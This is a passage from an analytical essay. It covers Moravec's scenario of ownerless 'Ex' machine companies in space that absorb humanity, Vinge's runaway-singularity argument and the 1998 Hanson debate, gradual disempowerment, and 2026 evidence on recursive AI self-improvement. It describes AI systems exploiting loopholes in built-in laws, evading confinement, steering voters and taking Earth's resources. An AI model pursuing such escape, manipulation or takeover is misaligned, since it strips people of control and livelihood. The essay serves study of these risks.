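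People could be dangerous too, so the built-in laws would limit the powers that companies could sell them. Anyone who wanted to become a machine without limits would have to give up their legal status as a human, along with their pension, vote, police protection and right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money to set up a home in space.

In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, Platt objected that the police and antitrust clauses were a second set of rules to repair failures of the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people built the machines and the laws that control them, and called this the most important thing humanity would ever do.

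Scott Alexander raised a more specific problem in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay about companies that run without people. Companies already look for loopholes in regulations that prevent them from making a profit. A superintelligent company with a goal and a list of prohibitions would do the same, and if it were clever enough it would always find one. Moravec's design avoids part of this problem because obeying the law is one of the company's goals, but so is making money. The simple scoring programs would also have to recognise every bad outcome that a far cleverer reasoning program could find. A period of adjustment helps only if people notice the bad outcomes and can still change the software.

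### How companies and people become Exes

Competition and taxes drive companies off the planet. Everyday goods have become too cheap to earn much, so each company has to keep inventing new ones before its competitors do. This research requires large, dangerous facilities, which voters tax heavily on Earth. Space has plentiful sunlight, a vacuum that is harmless to machines, and room for dangerous experiments. A company could send a small "seed" colony of robots to an asteroid, where they would use local material to build a research station of almost any size. The station would send designs home and receive reports on what customers liked.

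When the station's law-abiding parent company goes bankrupt, as must happen fairly often in a competitive economy, the station carries on without an owner. Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He called these ownerless divisions Exes, and used the same word for humans who had given up their legal status to leave Earth. His own safeguards are partly responsible for both kinds of Ex. The taxes push research off the planet, the antitrust rules maintain the competition that bankrupts parent companies, and the escape clause lets the most ambitious humans leave too.

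The safeguards also weaken in space. An orphaned station still has the law in its software, but it rarely deals with customers, taxes or anything else the law covers. It also redesigns itself without instructions from voters, so the law affects it less and less. Former humans never had such laws built in. Moravec suggested that Earth's companies could extend their police clauses into a planetary defence, but no authority can order an overgrown Ex to split up.

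Moravec expected there to be many Exes even so. Some would merge and others divide, and most conflicts would end in a deal. War would be rare, he told Platt, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". That holds only while there are third parties strong enough to take advantage. If one Ex ever became stronger than all the others together, nothing in his account would stop it. (Some later writers have seen a single decision-maker as a remedy for this kind of competition.)

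An Ex that failed to keep up would probably lose its space, materials, energy and useful ideas to its neighbours. Moravec thought the same might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on "slow Earth", though a few could escape beyond the solar system or negotiate good terms for their absorption. In the 1995 interview he said more bluntly, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." He expected the takeover to be quick and painless, and gave his forecast a probability of at least 50%.

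Moravec gives much the same account in *Robot*. According to *Robots* (1999), The Futurist's summary of the book, people retire as early as 2050 and own the robot companies only in name. Moravec mused there that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets, which sounds like a weaker position than the one voters held in his 1993 account.

### Outgrowing Earth without a rebellion

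Machines could come to dominate even if every robot on Earth stays obedient. Suppose, as an invented example, that the space economy starts at 1% of the size of Earth's and grows 10% a year, while Earth's grows 3%. The ratio of the space economy to Earth's rises by a factor of 1.10/1.03 each year, so the two are the same size after ln(100)/ln(1.10/1.03) ≈ 70 years.

| Years (illustration only) | Earth's economy | Space economy | Space's share of the total |
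|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 35 | 281 | 28 | 9% |
| 70 | 792 | 790 | 50% |
| 105 | 2,228 | 22,194 | 91% |
| 140 | 6,269 | 623,700 | 99% |

Earth gets richer in every row of the table, but after 140 years, with about 63 times its original income, it has only 1% of the total. People might not feel that anything was wrong, because their pensions would keep rising. For the first few decades, the space economy would mostly be a source of better products, and people could still control it fairly easily.

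The result depends mainly on the gap between the growth rates. If the space economy grew 5% a year instead of 10%, it would need about 240 years to catch up with Earth's. Starting size matters less. At 10% growth, starting at a tenth of the size adds only 35 years. Moravec gave reasons to expect a gap, including lighter regulation, stronger competition and abundant energy, but he had no way to estimate how large it would be. Growth of 10% a year can't continue forever, but energy needn't limit it for a long time, because Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

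The table shows Earth falling behind, but an Ex would absorb Earth only if it also wanted the planet's matter and was able to take it. Switzerland, Moravec's own example, has survived for centuries beside much larger economies.

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec supplied a motive for machines to turn Earth into computing hardware (Moravec, 1992). He estimated that storing a human mind with a simulated body and surroundings takes about 10¹⁸ bits, so a city of a million takes 10²⁴. If a computer can store one bit in every 100 atoms, the matter of the solar system could hold 10³⁰ such cities. Earth, with about 10⁵⁰ atoms, could hold 10²⁴ cities on the same assumptions. Leaving the planet as it is would look very wasteful to a machine that valued computation above everything else.

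The Exes' ability to take Earth depends partly on its defences. Earth could spend a larger share of its income on defence, but in the example a tenfold increase in that share gives it only about 35 more years, because the space economy grows tenfold relative to Earth's in that time.

### Who protects people who produce nothing?

Long before the Exes arrive, humans depend on property rights and votes to keep an income they no longer earn. Moravec's argument about shareholders casts doubt on the protection that property rights offer. He expected the majority to take away the privileges of idle owners because the owners were few and did nothing useful. Under his pension plan, no human does useful work either, but he avoided concluding that robots would take away human privileges by denying robots both the vote and the desire for one.

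The Gulf states are good evidence that a government can support its citizens generously without needing their work. But they are monarchies, and their citizens have much less political power than Moravec's voters would need. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about the gradual loss of control to AI, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from states that live on oil, which political scientists call rentier states. Such states don't need to tax their people, so they can pay less attention to them, and they use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. Moravec himself noted that poorer neighbours were a danger to these countries. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition of stronger states had to fight to free it.

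Governments have usually needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives the people some leverage. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. In Moravec's economy, robots do the policing as well, and voters buy the force they need from robot companies. If the companies' built-in obedience fails, voters have nothing else to bargain with. Alexander similarly argued that automated companies turn the political problem of regulating business into the technical problem of building an AI with the right goals, which he thought was much harder.

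Moravec also described two ways voters could lose influence while the law stays in force. First, companies competing for customers would build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". These customers also vote on the laws that govern the companies, and Moravec didn't discuss what happens when the companies steer their votes too. Second, he expected countries to break up into small "tribes" that set their own taxes. Since companies would no longer need a workforce, they could move to whichever tribe taxed them least. Moravec thought this would teach people "modesty of expectation", but it could also push pensions down everywhere. All companies need customers with money, but each does better if others pay the taxes. He told Blair that international rules could make robot companies pay taxes to the local people wherever they settle.

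The strongest reason for optimism is that machines might need property law for their own dealings. A company that sees others rob humans has some reason to fear being robbed next. Alexander thought that automated companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect growth, and that this might include not killing humans. But past governments have often confiscated one group's property while protecting everyone else's. Machines could likewise deny protection to humans, whom they would find easy to tell apart from machines.

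Human owners also matter less once companies can survive by trading with each other. Alexander imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could sell to each other forever without a human customer. He thought such loops would arise only by accident, because human investors have no reason to pay for them. Moravec's orphaned research station is such an accident, because human investors paid for it to serve human customers and it keeps operating after both have disappeared.

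### Would the Exes be decent?

Moravec argued that competition in space would reward good behaviour. Humans can maintain personal relationships with about two hundred people, but an Ex could remember its dealings with billions, as credit bureaus do. Exes also live indefinitely. An honest Ex would therefore find partners easily, while a cheat would suffer from its bad reputation for a very long time.

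This argument is sound when the partner is worth keeping. Suppose an Ex earns 10 a year by trading with a neighbour, or can seize the neighbour's resources once for a gain of 50. At an interest rate of 5%, trade that continues forever is worth 10/0.05 = 200, so the Ex does better by trading. If the neighbour falls behind until the trade brings in only 1 a year, it's worth 20, and the Ex does better by seizing the resources. Humans on Earth would be like the neighbour who has fallen behind, and they would keep getting less useful.

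A bad reputation could still deter an Ex from stealing from humans if other Exes refused to deal with it, but they have little reason to refuse unless they expect the same treatment. Lenders, similarly, don't turn away a farmer for slaughtering cattle. Moravec compared the relation between superminds and human concerns to that between humans and bacteria, which suggests that Exes could be scrupulously honest with each other while ignoring people.

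Any Ex might fall behind one day, so all of them have some interest in a rule that protects the weak. Moravec evidently didn't expect such a rule to hold, because in his account the Exes that fall behind get eaten. Reputation also requires that others can recognise an Ex after it has rebuilt itself. Moravec relied here on what he called constitutions, basic principles that an Ex almost never changes while it constantly redesigns everything else. A constitution helps only if other Exes can check that it hasn't changed.

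### What selection would keep

Moravec expected the machines to keep some traits from their human origins. He thought that former companies would retain much of corporate law in their constitutions and that former humans would mostly stay decent. But he also expected constitutions to evolve as successful ones spread and failed ones disappeared, so human values would last only as long as they were useful or did no harm.

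*Pigs in Cyberspace* follows this process for uploaded humans, who live alongside AIs in a vast computer network and have to pay for their memory and processing time. Those who can't earn enough shrink and disappear, or merge with others. An uploaded human starts at a disadvantage because it needs a simulated body and a world of familiar objects to stay sane. Moravec compared an uploaded human to someone in a diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. It can save money by dropping the simulated body and keeping only the sensations it notices. It can then buy better thinking programs from the AIs to replace its own, one at a time. Each purchase makes sense, but the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

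The argument holds only if resources are scarce. As long as there is plenty of unclaimed matter, an inefficient mind can move elsewhere and survive. Moravec accepted this but expected the supply to shrink as the machines spread. Small handicaps would then add up. A mind whose annual growth rate is one percentage point below its rivals' loses more than half its relative size in a century.

However, selection might be less thorough than the essay suggests. Evolution is efficient among animals because huge numbers of them reproduce and die. Exes reproduce less and mostly rebuild themselves, and some are as large as planets. With so few of them, luck would matter a lot, and odd human traits could survive because the exes that had them happened to do well. Moravec wrote that the survivors would be the "lucky few" who made mostly correct choices. He also thought that superminds would occasionally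 recreate human history in detailed simulations, using almost none of their resources. Competition might allow these simulations, but it wouldn't give superminds a reason to run them.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* revived interest in the idea that humans could lose control through competition. It cites Alexander's essay but not Moravec. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't work without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. AI could replace human workers, leaving most people with little money to spend.

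The 2025 account by Kulveit and colleagues shares much of Moravec's mechanism. Companies that insist on human decision-makers lose to companies that don't, so control passes to machines without the machines plotting to take it. People may get richer as this happens, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The later rows of the table above are an extreme case of it. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Moravec's Exes would take such resources directly, while in the 2025 account ordinary prices could be enough to put them out of people's reach.

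The most important difference is that Moravec considers law-abiding machines safe and generous and sees the danger in those that leave Earth, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose control on Earth to AI systems that each do what their owners ask. This does not require a sudden jump in ability. In their account, governments need their citizens less as they come to depend on taxes from AI companies. Companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. AI systems also produce more of the culture through which people decide what they want. Moravec said little about this beyond his remark about toddlers.

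Kulveit and colleagues also challenge Moravec's main remedy, pensions for everyone. If the state pays everyone's income, people depend on it completely while it no longer depends on them, so pensions solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. This is a serious objection, though it doesn't show that people would be better off without pensions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and redistributing the money, alongside rules that require human oversight and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries that adopt them may lose ground to countries that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

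*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns their scenario into a flowchart that runs from capable AI to widespread use, then lost jobs, then people who can't meet their basic needs. It proposes managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. This response is close to Moravec's pension, but the flowchart leaves out the political dependence that makes the pension risky.

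In a published reply, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that society in their scenario slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people usually respond to new technology by organising, fighting over it and changing its course. People also respond to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and the belief that AI is about to take over could cause a political upheaval well before any machine is capable of taking over. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

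This criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that each attempt to use one institution against another increases reliance on an institution that is itself becoming less responsive to people. The disagreement is about how strong resistance would be. Jedlička can cite many historical examples of successful resistance, but in all of them the people resisting could strike, refuse to fight or withhold taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these powers. Jedlička's point is most convincing about the early years, when employers and governments still need people.

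Moravec expected people to resist and to win at least once, since the pensions in his account exist only because voters rise up against the owners of robot companies. After that, people have little to do except protect their benefits. He told Platt that people like himself were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". Yet the companies in his account need large facilities in space before there can be any Exes, and for decades the voters who tax those companies could also refuse to let them build there.

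## Vinge's account of a sudden runaway in intelligence

In Moravec's account, voters have decades in which to tax robot companies and rewrite their laws. Vinge thought people might get no such period. A mind more intelligent than any human would speed up the research that had produced it, so its successor would arrive sooner. In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued for this in five steps:

1. Technology will soon produce greater-than-human intelligence by at least one of several routes.
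2. Once such an intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster.
3. This progress will include the creation of still more intelligent minds, in still less time.
4. The process will therefore run away, perhaps too fast for anyone to control.
5. The world that results will be so different that people's existing models of the future will stop working.

Vinge listed four ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. Researchers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single mind. People might become so closely connected to their computers that the users themselves count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

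Only one of these four routes has to work, and Vinge counted this as a further reason for confidence. But he also noted that the three routes involving computers depend largely on better hardware, so they could fail together, which weakens this reason. If each route has, say, a 30% chance of success and all four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. If the three computer routes succeed or fail together, it drops to 51%.

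Step 2 relies on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a new trait by letting animals live or die with it. Humans can simulate the consequences of an action in their heads before they try it, and Vinge estimated that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Computers that ran such simulations much faster still would make another jump of the same kind. The analogy makes step 2 plausible, but it draws on only one earlier jump, and human thought differs from natural selection in more than speed.

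Vinge wrote that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century. He mentioned a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take a few hours. Vinge thought the event that starts the runaway might surprise even the researchers responsible, who could believe they were just adjusting settings on another failed program.

### Faster minds and different minds

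Vinge distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a human-like mind that runs faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a different and more capable kind of mind. He found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he illustrated the difference with a dog. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of thought. He suggested that rewiring the mind before speeding it up might give a different result.

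A mind running at a million times human speed, Vinge's example, would experience about 19,000 years in one week. To it, a question that takes ten seconds to ask would seem to last nearly four months, and a day-long experiment about 2,700 years. The extra speed would therefore help most in work that needs little contact with the outside world, such as mathematics or programming, and much less in work such as testing a medicine. Vinge suspected that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

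He used the same example against a proposal by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler thought people could use superhuman machines safely if they confined the machines or built rules into them, and examined the results. Vinge replied that confinement was impractical because the machine would have vastly more time to think than its keepers, who would still want its advice. He also expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than unrestricted ones, which competitors would then prefer. Moravec relied on built-in rules too, but he expected companies to suppress any other company that broke them.

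### When self-improvement runs away

Step 3 doesn't guarantee step 4. Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how long each generation takes compared with the one before. If the first generation takes *T* years and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, the total time is

*T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *r*), provided that *r* is less than 1.

If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series fits within 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 years. If each takes 90% as long, the series fits within 20 years. If *r*, the ratio of each generation's length to the previous one's, is 1 or more, the series has no end date, and if *r* is above 1, progress slows down.

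| Time for each generation, starting from two years | Tenth generation takes | First ten take | All generations take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 1.4 days | Just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 90% as long as the one before | 9 months | 13 years | 20 years |
| Same as the one before | 2 years | 20 years | No limit |
| 10% longer than the one before | 4.7 years | 32 years | No limit |
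| Thinking time halves, but tests always take 6 months | 6 months | 8 years | No limit |

If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the second through tenth generations take less than two years together. If each takes 90% as long, the process still runs away, but governments would have more than a decade to notice what was happening.

The last row shows how easily a step that doesn't speed up can prevent a runaway. Suppose that 18 months of the first generation's two years go into thinking and six into building and testing. Even if thinking eventually takes no time, building and testing still limit researchers to two new generations a year. That is four times the original pace and could transform the world within a couple of decades, but the pace can't rise any further.

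The series also leaves out how much each generation improves on the last. Even if endless generations fit within four years, intelligence would level off if the gains shrank quickly enough, as in the earlier example about Good's argument. A runaway therefore needs generations that keep getting shorter and gains that don't dwindle. Vinge gave a reason to expect shorter generations, but he wrote little about the size of the gains.

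### Predicting an unpredictable future

Vinge writes in his abstract that the human era will end shortly after superhuman intelligence appears. But according to step 5 of the argument, nobody can foresee what happens after that point. If this is literally true, it is unclear how he can know that the human era will end.

People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can't guess the grandmaster's moves, but can be fairly sure of losing. That prediction depends on knowing that the grandmaster wants to win. Without some idea of what a superhuman mind wants, a person can't say whether it would rule humans, help them or ignore them.

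If "the human era" means the period in which humans were the most intelligent beings on Earth, Vinge's prediction comes true by definition when a superhuman mind appears. If the end of the era means that humans lose control or die out, the prediction requires knowledge of the later world, which nobody has according to step 5. Vinge treated physical extinction only as a possibility, but he was confident that a superhuman machine wouldn't be humankind's tool, which is itself a claim about how the machine would behave.

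His practical advice has the same problem. Vinge compared the singularity to an avalanche, which people can't stop but might influence by choosing the initial conditions. He admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. But the advice makes sense only if people can foresee something about the result, because otherwise they would have no reason to prefer one nudge to another.

### One mind or many

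Vinge never settled how many superhuman minds would emerge. In one passage he imagined that people's machines might seem to wake "as a whole", which suggests a single mind. Elsewhere he wrote of benevolent gods, in the plural, and of larger minds that use human-like ones as components. These components might be human-level programs that control devices or process signals, and their devotion to their jobs would look like madness in a person. He thought this fate might be scarier than extinction.

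Step 4 depends on how many superhuman minds there are. Several with different goals might restrain each other, and humans might find allies among them, but a single mind would face no such check. An argument that progress will be fast doesn't show which of these situations people would be in, so Vinge has a stronger case that humans couldn't control the runaway than that the machines couldn't.

Vinge might have replied that the question assumes minds with fixed boundaries. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy, merge and split parts of themselves. In a short 1996 essay, which he appended to his replies to critics two years later, he imagined billions of connected nodes, many of them superhuman. Large minds would form to work on a hard problem and then break up into smaller ones, and the losers of a competition would continue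 as part of the winners. He compared this to bacteria, which swap genes across species, and to companies, whose knowledge often survives in other businesses after they fail.

Moravec also expected machines to absorb the losers, but he thought this would be bad for old-fashioned humans. Vinge's version is gentler because it assumes that the winners want the losers' knowledge. They could well want the knowledge of another superhuman mind, but a slow human mind may know nothing that they don't already know.

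### Intelligence amplification

Two of Vinge's four routes raise human intelligence directly, by improving the brain or by connecting it more closely to computers. He called this alternative to building a separate machine mind *intelligence amplification*, and counted ordinary networks and better interfaces as steps towards it. He thought that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

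Vinge considered this road much easier than pure artificial intelligence. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human brain, so engineers could build on a working mind without first having to understand it completely. He suggested projects that ordinary computer science departments could begin at once:

- Let teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, to encourage research on how they work together.
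- Build tools that combine an artist's judgement with a computer's ability to produce images.
- Design decision-support programs that the user can guide, so that the advice doesn't all flow from the machine.
- Treat a group of people on a local network as one "combination organism", and work out rules that help it keep its attention on a problem.

Vinge also proposed direct connections to the nervous system. Even a link that carried only 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who otherwise have to pick words from a menu. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but surgeons would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge number of electrodes precisely. Adding a fast new channel alongside the existing ones would be harder still. Vinge thought the electrodes might have to be in place while the brain was growing, so he suggested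 experiments on animal embryos.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer, because humans would take part in the change instead of watching it. By the end of the discussion he was sure only that it deserved consideration and might give people more options. Amplified humans would keep an evolved tendency to treat competition as deadly, whereas a machine built from scratch might lack it and be more benign. Amplification could also create the "sinister elite" that one of his reviewers had warned of.

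Amplification may also fail to keep humans involved because, in a team of one person and one computer, the computer can improve every year while the person's brain stays mostly the same. Unless engineers also improve the brain, its share of the work shrinks. The two routes through the human mind could therefore have the same outcome as the others, but with a longer period in which people contribute something useful.

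### The 1998 exchange

Five years after the essay, the economist Robin Hanson tried to subject Vinge's idea to proper criticism. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered each one, and a two-week debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

Hanson argued that improvements get harder because people make the easiest ones first. For example, schools teach the most useful ideas early, and factory workers learn more slowly as they gain experience. Computer aids had made engineers much more capable, but their design problems had also become harder, so chip progress hadn't sped up. In terms of the table above, he saw no reason to assume that *r* would be less than 1. Vinge didn't answer this directly in his replies. To defend a fast transition, he returned to his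 analogy about simulations.

In a post on Vinge's timing claims, Hanson offered two counterexamples to the idea that faster processors mean faster progress. Progress sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. He wrote that most people would accept that superhuman minds might transform the world over a billion years, but that Vinge expected about the same change within a few years and had not given an analysis to support this.

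Hal Finney, another participant, defended Vinge by suggesting that computers might have little effect on the rate of progress until their total power exceeded that of all human brains, and a large effect after that. Hanson replied that even if computing power then dominated the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy would double only about every two years (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). That would be astonishing by historical standards, but much slower than a change over weeks.

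Hanson thought the clearest argument for a runaway came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky supposed that computers double in speed every two years and then take over the research. At double speed they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, as in the first row of the table. Hanson replied that if the doubling time depends on how much brainpower goes into the research, it should already have fallen in proportion to the growth in the number of people designing computers. He doubted that it had, or that hiring twice as many the next year would halve it.

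Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model only to illustrate positive feedback. He didn't consider it realistic, partly because it left out improvements in the quality of thought. That omission weakens the model as a forecast, but Hanson's objection still applies, since better minds would also face harder problems.

*Superhuman minds may be understandable.* Hanson pointed out that a goldfish can't understand humans because it can't think abstractly. Humans can, so they might understand a more capable mind at least in outline. Finney added that even insects predict humans well enough for their own purposes, as when a butterfly avoids anything large. Nick Bostrom, another participant, noted that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

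Vinge conceded more to this objection than to any other. He still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he admitted he had no decisive argument for it. He retreated to the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He had also come to think that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might not be much deeper than a human's. It might base its decisions on extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by vast unconscious processing.

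The philosopher Max More expected a "surge" rather than a singularity. He thought even a sudden jump in intelligence would have gradual effects, because a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and institutions. Vinge still thought the transition would be very fast, but he hoped he was wrong because a slow one would be much safer. He disagreed more firmly with the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who thought the superhuman few would still depend on everyone else for physical necessities. Vinge expected them to build their own infrastructure soon.

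*Superintelligence may not dominate.* Michael Nielsen, a physicist, compared humans and superhuman machines to humans and bacteria, which both thrive without competing for quite the same things. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that the machines might prefer to live somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star. However, he worried that second-rate and third-rate superhumans might stay in places that people wanted.

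Damien Sullivan argued that large companies are already superhuman. Nobody fully understands an airliner, but an aircraft company can build one, and its chief executive makes decisions that depend on more work than any individual could do. Vinge took seriously a related idea, the "Metaman" scenario, in which humanity and its machines gradually become a single organism. He considered this probably a very gentle path. If Sullivan is right, superhuman intelligence doesn't by itself cause runaway progress, because companies have existed for centuries.

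Hanson ended up frustrated. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific analysis in mind, but concluded that Vinge used "singularity" to mean little more than that big changes would follow superhuman intelligence. Finney and colleagues also report Vinge's ranking of the possibilities, which he called a foolish bet. He put a very sudden takeoff first, arising from large numbers of small networked processors. He put no singularity at all second, because people would fail to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third.

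*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) presents a growth model with a slow mode, limited by people's willingness to save, and a fast mode, limited only by the world's wealth. Historical trends suggested to Hanson that the economy might switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half. He thus accepted that growth could become explosive, but derived it from investment and placed it more than a century after Vinge's window.

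### If the singularity doesn't happen

Vinge explained more clearly why a runaway might not happen than how it would. In his 1998 replies, he called the most likely obstacle "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, the effectiveness of the best possible software grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's power. A millionfold improvement in hardware is about twenty doublings, and each doubling would add the same amount to what software can do. Exponential progress in chips would then give only linear progress in software. He claimed only that historians in 2050 might believe something like this rule, not that it was true.

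He also named a sign that would distinguish the two futures. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers kept trying to specify every detail of a large system. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, the singularity was more likely, and within ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in biological terms. This was a good forecast, since artificial neural networks began to outperform older methods of image recognition in 2012, and developers now train the strongest AI systems on data without writing rules for all their behaviour. The change is evidence against one obstacle to superhuman intelligence, but it doesn't show that progress will be sudden once such intelligence exists.

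Vinge returned to the subject in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*. In one scenario, hardware and software settle into a lasting equilibrium, and some programmers are relieved to finally have time to do things properly. The slides for *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) give a fuller history of an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which large automation projects fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Customers stop buying faster chips because nobody can write programs that use them. Manufacturers then slow their research, and hardware progress ends well before it reaches any physical limit.

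He sketched three futures that could follow:

- In "A Return to MADness", large nuclear arsenals again threaten mutual destruction, perhaps with environmental stress making war more likely.
- In the "Golden Age", people become wiser and population falls peacefully until everyone has a high standard of living.
- In the "Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers.

Vinge found the Wheel of Time scenario much more plausible than the Golden Age, and he recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as the best hope for long-term survival. He still thought the singularity was the most likely near-term outcome, barring a catastrophe. But his account of a future without a singularity shows that he didn't find that prospect reassuring, since humans would remain the most capable beings and would still have their weapons.

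As of 2026, the Age of Failed Dreams looks unlikely in the form Vinge described, because developers have found a use for faster hardware and demand for it has grown. This does not show whether AI is now speeding up its own development.

### Evidence from 2026

The companies that build AI already use it in their research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in *When AI builds itself* how its staff at first wrote all their own code, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 had agents that could write and edit entire files. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one.) The early stages are intelligence amplification in Vinge's sense, and the later ones gradually move the work from the person to the machine. Anthropic warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control.

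OpenAI's researchers have adopted these tools quickly. The median researcher there spent almost nothing on agents in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day in late August, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to a new model. If he is right, a better model led directly to more AI work on AI research, as a feedback loop requires. However, the chart measures only spending, so it doesn't show how much faster researchers made discoveries.

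A direct test gave a less impressive result. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers try to shorten the time needed to train a small language model. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, an average gain of a little over 4% each. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each further 1% took people roughly 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

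This was a hard test because people had already found the easier improvements, but a runaway would have to continue under the same conditions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) similarly describes AI agents as picking the low-hanging fruit of AI research. It compares an agent that helps to optimise a program to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the harvest speeds up for a while and then depends on people again. These findings fit well with Hanson's 1998 objection about easy improvements.

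*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to combine such evidence. It begins with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

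The model contains two feedback loops. In one, past discoveries affect how hard the next ones are to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the two loops together to get a total, *E*:

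*E* = (effect of *A* on new discoveries) + (effect of *A* on AI ability) × (effect of AI ability on new discoveries).

When *E* is below 1, growth slows down unless people add more researchers or computers. When it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, growth keeps accelerating even if nobody adds anything, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

This condition matches the earlier arithmetic of generations. If each generation doubles *A* and *E* stays constant, each takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the one before. Each would take half as long if *E* were 2, and 90% as long if *E* were about 1.15. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the effect of past discoveries alone is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more researchers. Hanson was therefore right that improvements get harder in ordinary technology. A runaway in AI would have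 to come from the feedback loop through AI ability.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this loop would make acceleration self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale, made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from the speed-up that engineers report puts the gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold.

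The 9% relies on engineers' reports about their own work, and both figures are uncertain enough that the gap between them could be an error. In a note on the paper, two of its co-authors at METR (2026) call the estimates very loose and a first draft. The return also seems to be rising, so the shortfall in 2026 may not persist. The evidence suggests that feedback is speeding up research but is not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. How long that will remain true is hard to tell from this evidence.

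Even if *E* passes 1, it may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues list several things that could run short, including human judgement about which ideas are worth trying, good training data, and computers to run experiments or the AI researchers themselves. Such shortages would have the same effect as the six months of testing in the table. AI might also become excellent at improving AI programs without improving much at other work, so a runaway inside the laboratory could have modest effects outside it. METR doesn't consider the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

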